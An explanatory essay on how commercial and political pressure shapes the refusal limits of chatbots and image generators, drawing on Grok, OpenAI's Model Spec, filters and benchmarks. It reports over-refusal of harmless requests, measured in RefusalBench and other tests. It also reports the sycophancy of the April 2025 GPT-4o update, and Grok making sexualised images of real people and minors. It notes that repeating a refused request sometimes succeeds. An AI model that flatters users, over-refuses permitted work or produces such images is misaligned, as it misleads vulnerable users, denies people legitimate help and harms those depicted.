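# How commercial and political pressure shapes the safety limits of chatbots and image generators

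## What is being governed, and who applies the pressure?

Companies that run AI chatbots and image generators decide which requests their products will refuse. They write rules, train models to follow them and add filters, and they revise these measures as users, investors, courts and governments push for more limits or fewer. During 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, loosened the limits on sexual content in its chatbot Grok, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. In March 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by contrast shelved a planned erotic mode for adults, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Both companies wanted more users and both had regulators watching them, so citing "commercial pressure" or "political pressure" explains little unless we also know who applied it, over which outputs, and by what means.

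### Rules, safeguards and refusals

A content policy is a company's written rules on what its AI product may produce and what people may use it for. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that enforces those rules, such as training, filters, age checks or account bans. A company can have a strict policy and weak safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that xAI's policy already prohibited the sexualisation of children when Grok posted images of minors in minimal clothing around New Year 2026.

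Even a company that tries hard to enforce its rules succeeds only partly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against published rules of behaviour. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% compliance and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. In the main comparison, the model being tested also graded the answers, so the scores may be too high. Those models are old now, but OpenAI conceded in October 2026 that its current ones "do not yet fully reflect" its rulebook, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

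A refusal is an answer that declines all or part of a request. Partial refusals are common. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In one of its examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, and the model should write the story but leave out the explicit part.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless or lawful request that the policy was meant to allow. OpenAI treats it as an error. In one of its examples, a short, balding computer science professor asks to be roasted, and the reply "Sorry, I can't assist with that" counts as a violation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives another example, in which the model breaks the rules by raising ethical objections before it helps with a business plan for a tobacco company. So a company that loosens a safeguard may be correcting an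 error. But whether a refusal is an error depends on what the policy was meant to allow, and the company can change the policy. ChatGPT's refusal to write erotica for adults followed the rule as written, but would have been an error under the planned adult mode.

### Four kinds of output

Some outputs are illegal almost everywhere, most clearly child sexual abuse material (CSAM). No user group, investor or party campaigns openly for a chatbot that makes it, so nearly all the open pressure is for tighter limits, and the argument is about enforcement. OpenAI lists CSAM among its "red lines", which a rewrite of its Model Spec left unchanged while altering much else, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. In November 2026 the company released a detection tool, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. What counts as illegal also changes.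 A European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs, took effect in early December 2026, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

Encouraging a user to self-harm belongs with outputs that are dangerous but often lawful, though some legal systems punish a person who does this deliberately. A chatbot may also fail by omission. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews media for families, found that Grok pointed users to resources or trusted adults only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. The danger depends on who is asking, and written rules about words handle that badly, so critics press for age checks and design changes as well as refusals. After families of teenagers sued, OpenAI introduced a system that estimates age from behaviour, according to AFP. But some users value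 the intimacy that worries the critics. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that almost six thousand people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it, and that some mourned lost friendships and romances.

What a chatbot should say about abortion is politically contested. OpenAI's 2025 rules allow persuasive political writing for a broad audience but forbid, for instance, a letter aimed at 32-year-old Black men to win their support for abortion bans. That rule restricts whom the text may target but doesn't define a fair answer. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes conservatives who object to left-leaning chatbots and liberals who fear that companies are courting the Trump administration, and it finds merit in both criticisms. A chatbot that avoids politics also frustrates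 people who want help with political questions. Because no change satisfies everyone, it matters a great deal which side can currently hurt the company.

Some outputs mainly embarrass somebody. Suppose an online shop's support bot, built on a developer's model, insults a shopper. The insult probably breaks no law and endangers nobody, but the shop may cancel its contract with the developer. OpenAI's 2025 rules prohibit gratuitous abuse by default, though a user who wants a roast can switch this off. The rules also list protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as a goal. Businesses can settle such disputes privately, so the public record probably understates them.

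Many outputs fall into several groups at once. A fake picture of a real adult in underwear may be a crime in one country and lawful in the next. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that in January 2026 X, the social network that xAI owned, promised to block such images "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". Erotica for adults is even harder to classify because it is generally lawful in the United States, worrying if children reach it, embarrassing to some companies and a selling point for others. These differences partly explain how xAI and OpenAI could take such different positions on it.

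According to The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), Nate Persily of Stanford Law School said that any broad restriction on hateful but legal AI speech would violate US constitutional protections, though a court might hold a developer liable for defamation. US officials who dislike a chatbot's lawful answer therefore have reason to look for means other than a ban.

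### Developer, business customer, platform

A model's output may pass through the hands of three companies before most people see it. The developer trains the model. A business customer builds a product on it, such as the shop's support bot. A platform spreads the result when the insulted shopper posts a screenshot. (OpenAI's own documents use "developer" for the business customer; here the word means the company that trains the model.)

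Each company controls something different. The developer decides how the model behaves and which limits no customer may remove, but it often knows little about where the model is being used. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 rules that a model serving a business customer cannot tell whether there is a separate end user. The business customer adds its own instructions within the developer's limits. OpenAI gives it wide latitude, reasoning that businesses with "overly restrictive rules" will lose out to competitors. The platform cannot retrain the model, but it can take a post down or stop it spreading.

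Laws follow these divisions. In September, Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, warned technology firms that they had weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. That duty falls on platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to deal with the risks they create, whereas the ban on nudification tools applies to the tools themselves.

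xAI filled all three roles. It trained Grok, offered it as a product and ran X, where Grok answered users and posted its pictures in public. (SpaceX, another Musk company, bought xAI in early 2026.) In such an arrangement no outside customer can threaten to switch models, and no separate platform can block the bot. Nor did common ownership make coordination easy. Safety staff at X struggled to work out which xAI team to contact with concerns, two people told Siddiqui and colleagues. X's usual check for CSAM compared uploads with a database of known images, and a freshly edited picture would not automatically match anything in it.

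Regulators also had more power over Grok because its developer owned X. The European Commission could use its powers over X to examine Grok. Ofcom, which opened its own investigation, can fine a company up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). A developer with no social network would have faced less regulatory pressure. OpenAI was in a similar position while it ran Sora, a social app for AI-made video that it began to wind down in March 2026.

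### Who can press, and how

| Source of pressure | Lever |
|---|---|
| Users, and people whom outputs harm | Leave, cancel, complain in public, sue |
| Rivals | Offer what the company refuses, or advertise a safer product |
| Business customers | Switch models, or write conditions into a contract |
| Investors | Withhold money, or challenge managers' plans |
| Advertisers | Pull their spending from a platform |
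| App stores | Remove an app or raise its age rating |
| Payment firms | Stop handling a company's card payments |
| Rights holders | Sue over copied work, or license it on conditions |
| Legislatures | Ban an output, require a safeguard, or protect a kind of speech |
| Regulators and prosecutors who investigate | Demand documents and, where the law allows, impose fines |
| Officials who sue | Ask a court for damages or an order |
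| Government buyers (procurement) | Refuse to buy products that fail their conditions |
| Officials acting informally | Threaten trouble or hint at favours without a binding order, a practice known as jawboning |

The rows down to rights holders are commercial, and the rest are political. Both kinds of pressure can push for looser or tighter limits. Some investors objected to ChatGPT's adult mode because they thought the risk to OpenAI's reputation outweighed the likely revenue, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AFP. Users also disagree with one another. Many asked OpenAI for a "grown-up mode" after it published its first rulebook in May 2024, while a June 2025 post on X about Grok editing photos of real women drew more than 27 million views.

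Governments also differ in the pressure they apply. The EU's nudification ban tightens limits. The Trump administration's order on "woke AI" tells federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Supporters see the order as removing a bias that developers built in, and the Brookings tests did find that mainstream chatbots still lean left. The Brookings researchers nonetheless regard the order as pressure to favour conservative beliefs under the name of neutrality. Whether the order loosens limits or adds new ones depends on which answers one thinks the models were wrongly withholding.

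Levers also affect one another. A rival's erotic chatbot matters more if users are likely to leave for it, and an investor worries more about reputation while regulators are asking questions. OpenAI dropped its plan during a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots and children, while families' lawsuits were pending, so classifying that decision as either commercial or political would be somewhat artificial.

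### What would show that pressure caused a change?

Companies seldom announce that they gave in to pressure, so the case that they did usually rests on other evidence. Internal documents are the strongest, especially those that staff wrote before anyone had to defend the outcome in public. Staff testimony comes next, then tests of a product's behaviour before and after a change, and timing alone is the weakest.

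Evidence of xAI loosening its safety limits comes from both documents and witnesses. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained a waiver that asked employees to accept work with sexual and other disturbing material. The waiver shows what xAI was preparing to do, but not why. The instructions for Grok's companion characters, which the reporters took from the website's source code, make the reason clearer. One told the character to leave users "wanting more right now". Two people also said that Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. xAI did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions, and former employees can bear grudges, but the instructions and the testimony both indicate that the company was chasing engagement.

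The evidence on OpenAI's adult mode is thinner. Press accounts describe objections from employees and investors, and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that advisers objected too. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. It was also cutting side projects, and it announced the end of Sora that same week. The objections were probably real and serious, but the accounts don't establish that OpenAI would have launched the feature without them.

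Before-and-after tests can show whether a chatbot's behaviour changed, but not who wanted the change. The Brookings researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and compared the answers with earlier results. Of the mainstream products, only Grok had moved clearly to the right, and only on one of the two quizzes. That counts against the idea that the whole industry had shifted its answers to suit Washington. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more of the questions than its predecessor had, and the researchers could only guess that the company had added safeguards. Such tests also miss pressure that stops a feature from launching, because there is no earlier behaviour to compare.

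A test gives better evidence of what caused a change when someone in charge has announced that change. In July 2025 Musk called one of Grok's political answers idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version answered the same question differently. This is good evidence that his intervention caused the change, but the pressure came from the company's owner, not from a customer or an official.

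Timing can mislead about why a company changed its safety limits, because companies under attack usually face several kinds of pressure in the same few days. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that xAI seemed to be adding safeguards in response to regulators and the public, but said she could not see the company's internal systems. Dates are sometimes more useful for ruling out a cause. X restricted Grok's image-making to paying users on 8 January 2026, according to The New York Times (2026), a few days before Ofcom opened its investigation. The investigation therefore cannot have caused the restriction, although X might have acted because it feared one.

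## How does a company set the line between answering and refusing?

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman in a dress and asks a chatbot to show her in a bikini. The woman may be the user, shopping for a swimsuit, or a classmate who knows nothing about it, and the request would be identical in both cases. The company decides how to handle such requests through its written rules, the model's training, the instructions and filters around the model, and limits on who may use the feature. Outside pressure affects the answer only when someone at the company changes one of these.

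### The written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec covers how the model should behave, and its usage policies cover what people may do with the product. Some of the Spec's rules are hard limits that no user or business customer can remove. The rest are defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else. Constantin reported that most rules were still defaults after the revision of 29 October 2026.

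Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its Model Spec. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that staff from research, product, legal, communications, global affairs and other departments give input before a broad group approves the change. So people whose job is to deal with customers, journalists and governments help to write the rules, and they can raise commercial and political concerns through the official process. That doesn't prove that they bend the rules for those audiences, and the Spec commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

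OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, three of which added or clarified protections. The September revision replaced flat refusals with "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever part of an answer it safely can. In October OpenAI added guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the chatbot, and in December it added rules for users under 18. The August 2026 revision covered how the model should relate to teenagers. The written rules are usually up to three months ahead of the models, because they include behaviour that OpenAI is still training.

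The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the SpaceX unit that makes the chatbot Grok, bars users from "undressing or nudifying real persons" and from showing them in an intimate or sexual context. It doesn't settle whether showing someone in a bikini on a beach counts. An older version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), is still online for comparison.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's Spec remains a set of rules for action. Outsiders can test a model against a rule more easily than against a description of good character. OpenAI similarly argues for detail, saying that people would have no specific boundary to debate if the only rule were "be helpful and safe".

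### Training

OpenAI filters the data for its image models before training them. Its September 2026 safety report, *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, mentions classifiers that reduce explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. A model trained on few such pictures should be worse at making them. But any useful image model learns what people, beaches and swimsuits look like and can combine them, so filtering does little to prevent edits that put someone in a bikini.

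Post-training has more influence on refusals. Human raters or automated graders score a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If a company tells its raters to mark down needless refusals, the model will refuse less, including on topics the instructions don't mention. User complaints can influence a model this way. OpenAI said its GPT-5.3 Instant update of March 2026 reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, and credited user feedback for the change.

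The results of training are hard to predict. OpenAI concedes that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. One version of its o4-mini model was meant only to improve the length of answers. OpenAI withdrew it in June 2025, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring showed a rise in content flags.

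### Instructions and filters around the model

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way for a company to change a model's behaviour, since it only has to change some text. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make ChatGPT more conversational, and xAI did it to change Grok's political answers. The system prompt can also have a large effect on refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 36 biology questions to five models under several system prompts. Depending on the wording, refusal rates shifted by less than 7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by between 27 and 87 for the three from other companies.

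Filters then check the request itself. In ChatGPT, a language model first compares it with OpenAI's policy and may refuse it before it reaches the image generator. A second model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, checks the uploaded photograph and the text together. The decision on the bikini request depends on this combined check, because neither the photograph nor the text would look bad alone. If the request passes, the monitor also checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

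OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. With the Sunburst version of the model, 77.0% of prompts led to a harmless picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that a user would have seen. For sexual content, the filters blocked 89.1% of prompts and 0.52% got through. The previous generator had let through 1.64% overall, but the improvement was not statistically significant. All these prompts were attempts to break the rules, so the test didn't measure how often the system blocks harmless requests.

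Business customers can add their own filter. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) documents a free classifier that scores text in 13 categories, and images in some of them. OpenAI rated its accuracy from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding harmful text without flagging much else. In figures from September 2024, the classifier scored 0.950 on sexual content but only 0.673 on self-harm instructions and 0.637 on threatening harassment.

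OpenAI warns that bias in training data may lead a classifier to treat any mention of a demographic group as a sign of hatred. To counter this, it added 69,000 artificial examples to the training data for an earlier version. Some aimed the same insult at a group of people and at an object, such as a "black blanket". The score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

To detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM), OpenAI compares files with a library of known images and runs a classifier from Thorn, a US child-safety organisation, on uploads to find new images. Fewer than five companies sell such classifiers, according to Tech Policy Press, and Thorn's and Google's account for most of the outside tools that platforms disclose. Outsiders know little about how well these classifiers work. OpenAI now lists a report on its own CSAM image classifier on its *Deployment safety* page.

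### Who is asking, and from where

A chatbot can apply different limits to different people if the company knows something about them. An age-prediction classifier estimates from a person's behaviour whether an account belongs to a minor. If it estimates that the user is under 18, the product applies stricter rules, and an adult misjudged as a minor needs a way to prove their age. When OpenAI announced its age-prediction plan in September 2025, it said it might ask for identity documents in some countries. It was already using Yoti, a firm that checks a photograph of the user or an official document, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025).

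Age prediction means that most users don't have to hand over documents, but it can mistake a 15-year-old who writes like an adult for one, or restrict an adult who asks for help with school work. OpenAI said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, which suggests it would rather restrict some adults than treat some teenagers as adults. The NYU centre wanted outside auditors to test the system, and worried that smaller companies would be tempted to sell the data from identity checks.

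Knowing a user's correct age doesn't help if the restricted version doesn't work. Common Sense Media found that Grok produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas with its "Kids Mode" switched on. In the bikini case, the company can't tell the age of the woman in the photograph from the age of the user.

In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image-making to paying users. Within a week it had also blocked the Grok account on X from editing real people into bikinis, even for subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). That month xAI also tried a limit by country, which applied where such images were illegal. A subscription fee reduces the number of people who can make these images, but it applies equally to someone shopping for clothes and someone tormenting a classmate.

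Account bans are the last step and rely on patterns of use. A company can tell much more about a user from bikini edits of twenty different classmates than from a single edit. SpaceX reserves the right to suspend or terminate accounts that break its policy. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for repeated biological misuse, and suspends some of the accounts it finds.

The speeds below are rough estimates, since companies seldom publish them.

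| Layer | Who controls it | How fast it can change | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification | Developer, across many departments | A day for the text, up to months for the behaviour | The full text, and at OpenAI dated revisions |
| Usage policy | Developer's policy and legal staff | A day | The full text, sometimes with older versions |
| Training data | Developer's researchers | Months, because it takes a new model | A general description |
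| Post-training | Developer's researchers | Days to weeks | Brief release notes, and changed answers |
| System prompt | Developer, and business customers in their own products | Minutes | Nothing, unless the company publishes it or somebody extracts it |
| Classifiers | Developer, and business customers who add their own | Hours for a new threshold, weeks for a new classifier | Some test results, rarely the threshold |
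| Age prediction | Developer, sometimes with an outside firm for identity checks | Hours for a new threshold | That it exists, and how it treats one's own account |
| Country and subscription limits | Product managers and lawyers | Hours | Almost everything, by testing from different accounts |
| Account bans | Enforcement staff | At once | The user's own ban, and totals if the company publishes them |

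The layers a company can change quickly are mostly the ones outsiders find hard to observe. A company can edit the system prompt or move a threshold within a day to satisfy an angry senator or a large customer, without changing its public rules. Careful readers can sometimes find traces of such changes in company reports. In its April 2026 report on the previous image generator, OpenAI described a monitor trained to reason about content policies. The September report adds "prompt intent", so OpenAI had apparently begun to train the monitor to consider what the user was trying to do.

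### When is blocking the cheaper choice?

A classifier gives each request a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which it blocks. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of a harmful output and R the cost of refusing a harmless request. Letting the request through costs p × H on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × R. Blocking is cheaper when

p × H > (1 − p) × R

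which rearranges to

p > R / (R + H).

If H is 99 and R is 1, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Suppose that 3% of requests like the bikini edit come from people targeting somebody else. That is above the threshold, so the company blocks all such requests. Then a rival starts to offer the edit, customers leave, and the company raises R, the weight it gives a refusal, to 10. The threshold rises to 10/109, about 9%, and the company allows the same requests, although they are as dangerous as before. A lawsuit that doubled H to 198 while R stayed at 1 would lower the threshold to about 0.5%.

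Companies don't publish how bad they consider a harmful output compared with a wrong refusal, and they may never write it down. But any threshold for blocking requests implies a ratio between the two. A company that blocks requests once the estimated chance of harm reaches 1% is behaving as if one harmful output is as bad as 99 wrong refusals.

Setting the line is harder when abuse is rare, because even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than abusive ones. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are abusive. Its classifier catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore stops 4,750 abusive requests, misses 250 and refuses 19,900 harmless ones. About four in five of the refused requests are harmless.

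The company could choose a looser setting that catches 80% of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. It would then miss 1,000 abusive requests and refuse 4,975 harmless ones. The table shows the total cost of each setting when H is 99.

| Setting | Abuse missed | Harmless requests refused | Cost if R = 1 | Cost if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 250 | 19,900 | 44,650 | 223,750 |
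| Loose | 1,000 | 4,975 | 103,975 | 148,750 |

The strict setting scores better when a refusal counts as 1, but the loose setting scores better when a refusal counts as 10, even though it lets through four times as much abuse. This is because 4.8% of the requests that only the strict setting blocks (750 of 15,675) are abusive. That share is above the formula's 1% threshold for a refusal weight of 1 but below its 9% threshold for a weight of 10.

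A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, so a company may refuse less without changing its view of H or R. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour gave this as one reason for looser image rules in March 2025, along with a greater regard for what users lose when a model refuses. An outsider who sees only that refusals have fallen can't tell how much each reason contributed.

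### How often do current models refuse harmless requests?

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending models harmless requests that look dangerous. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 5,914 such requests to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed, and Jordan separately recorded blocks by the companies' own classifiers. A human check of 100 replies matched the judges' verdict in 91% of the cases where the judges agreed.

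These models now almost never wrongly refuse prompts from the older tests. Jordan also sent the models 1,149 controversial prompts and repeated every refused prompt from the two sets four more times. Depending on the model, it refused between 9 and 144 prompts on some tries but responded differently on others. So a user who is refused may sometimes succeed by repeating the request. These tests consist of prompts chosen to look unsafe, so wrong refusals are surely rarer in ordinary use.

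*RefusalBench* covers biology, where a wrong refusal can halt a whole automated research project. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three questions about protein design. Within a set, the task stays the same but the target changes, such as from a human protein to one from the tuberculosis bacterium and then to a bacterial toxin. In May 2026, they asked 19 models all 141 questions five times each. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

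The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others. The researchers attribute this mainly to the service through which customers reach the models, and less to the models themselves, because 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals fell under the same reason, safety policy, and seemed to follow a few templates. This is some evidence for their explanation, but a model could also learn a standard refusal in post-training.

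Models that refused more often weren't necessarily better at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh for refusals overall but was the best at refusing the dangerous versions while answering the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 separated the two much less well than earlier versions had, and it was no better at spotting the dangerous ones. The scoring treats refusing the question about the toxin as correct, although a scientist working on a treatment might need the answer. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had met such refusals in their own work, so they have some interest in more permissive models.

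For image generators, *OVERT* (2025) offers 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 unsafe ones in nine categories. The prompts were generated automatically, and users can adapt them to their own idea of what is safe. They need to be adaptable because refusing a bikini edit is wrong under one company's policy and correct under another's.

### Are the policies too vague?

From a free-speech point of view, a broad and vague policy is a problem because people can't know in advance what they may make, and the company can refuse lawful art or satire whenever it becomes inconvenient. SpaceX's policy prohibits portraying any person "in a false light", which, read literally, covers a good deal of political caricature. In a complaint titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a user on OpenAI's forum asked what the company meant by "erotica" when it promised to allow it. Mowshowitz, who likes the Model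 Spec on the whole, objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

OpenAI said in February 2025 that it meant its Model Spec to cover every reason its models should refuse. It also argues that no set of rules can cover every case in advance, and it compares the Spec to a constitution that needs later rulings to interpret it. The model rarely knows a user's full situation or purpose, so some rules have to substitute for facts it can't check.

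OpenAI also accepts part of the criticism. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, its head of model behaviour wrote that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)", and that staff at AI companies should not decide what other people may create. OpenAI began to allow edits that its earlier image model had refused, such as making a person look heavier or their eyes look more Asian, because refusing implied that these features were offensive. It also let public figures opt out of being depicted, so its staff would not have to decide who was important enough to protect, and kept stricter rules for minors.

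These replies are more convincing about the rules than about the filters. A person whose bikini edit fails usually can't find out whether a written rule, the model's training or a classifier's threshold caused the failure. A clearer Spec would not help if the threshold was the cause.

### What the cost formula leaves out

The formula covers only answering and refusing, but a model can also answer in part. Most of OpenAI's test prompts for forbidden images produced a harmless picture instead of a block. In *RefusalBench*, half of 18 leading models tended to respond to the most sensitive questions with warnings and some help. A partial answer may satisfy only the shopper or only the abuser.

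It also treats every request as a separate event, but people retry blocked requests. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, 14 attempts would give someone a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but retrying is one reason companies ban accounts as well as block requests.

A more serious problem is that H and R fall on different people. A wrong refusal annoys a customer, who can cancel, while a harmful bikini edit hurts a classmate who may never have used the product. The company counts her injury only to the extent that she can sue, or that a regulator, journalist or business partner makes the company take notice. Suppose the true harm is 99 but the company counts only a tenth of it. With R at 1, the threshold rises to 1/10.9, again about 9%, because ignoring nine tenths of the harm has the same effect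 as counting each wrong refusal ten times. So a company could follow the formula and still be far too permissive from the classmate's point of view.

Some content can't be weighed this way. No company will state how many annoyed customers would justify allowing one image of child abuse, and the law doesn't accept such a trade. If H is infinite, the formula gives a threshold of zero, and the company would have to block everything because no classifier can be certain that a request is harmless. In practice, the company can ban more than the law does, for instance by refusing to show anyone who might be under 18 in a bikini. It would then wrongly refuse some adult shoppers, and it would still have to decide how young a person must look before the filter blocks the image.

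## How does competition for users loosen safety limits?

ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers, and OpenAI has used the votes to train its models. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also vote for answers that please them. Training on votes can therefore produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. This can weaken a safety limit even if the rules about refusals don't change, because a sycophantic model is less likely to tell someone that their plan is reckless.

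### How ratings become behaviour

In post-training, the score for each answer combines several measures, called reward signals, and user approval can be one of them. OpenAI's signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The trained model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

In a made-up example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the company's main measure of quality and 0.5 on user votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes make up a share w of the total score, the frank answer gets 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.3w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w passes one third. A developer could therefore raise the weight on votes from 20% to 30% and training would still favor the frank answer, but at 40% it would favor the flattering one.

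User approval also affects which version the company releases. The company tests several versions on small groups of users and compares how much people like each one and how often they return. If the most flattering version scores best, the company may release it even if nobody intended it to flatter users.

Competition makes companies care more about these results, because a user who finds one chatbot cold can switch to another. Companies track engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. xAI tracked "user active seconds", and ChatGPT's managers watched how many people came back each day or week.

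### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose among them. OpenAI kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return daily.

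HH combined fresher data with changes to memory and the use of feedback, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before a release, experienced staff also talk to the model and judge how it feels. Some of them thought HH was slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in this check and worried more about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, managers gave good test results more weight than a few people's unease.

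OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users immediately complained. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored a version from late March called GG, which was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were at fault. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors and that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, so GG stayed the default. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Such cases can't show how much the flattery contributed,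 and that question has since come before the courts in lawsuits over suicides.

OpenAI published two post-mortems. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities. In the second, more self-critical post-mortem, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and admitted that its release process had included no test for sycophancy. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

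The company's own account and its employees' testimony agree that user approval produced the change and was the deciding factor in releasing it, which is unusually good evidence of cause. The link to competition is less direct, because neither post-mortem mentions a rival and a monopolist might also have trained its model on user votes.

### What OpenAI changed, and how current models score

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists less sycophancy among its main advances. On a fixed set of test conversations, where a lower score is better, the newest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. In October OpenAI updated the model again with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's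 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that unsatisfactory replies to users in distress fell by 65% to 80%, and it introduces a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. That October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The link to competition is explicit because Turley cited competitive pressure and the safer model's weak appeal in the same message. The report does not say that he asked staff to bring back the flattery.

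OpenAI's newer safety reports make it hard to track sycophancy over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the default models ChatGPT received in August 2026, has sections on mental health and hallucinations but none on sycophancy. Its closest measure uses long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations. On emotional reliance, 96.1% of replies from the larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the policy, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced, which OpenAI treats as roughly a tie. On self-harm, compliance fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so violations about tripled. OpenAI released the model anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies. In April 2025 it had also given good results from real users more weight than a warning, but the 2026 trials looked for unsafe replies and not only for what people liked.

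OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. The card reports that the model scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s and refused fewer harmless requests.

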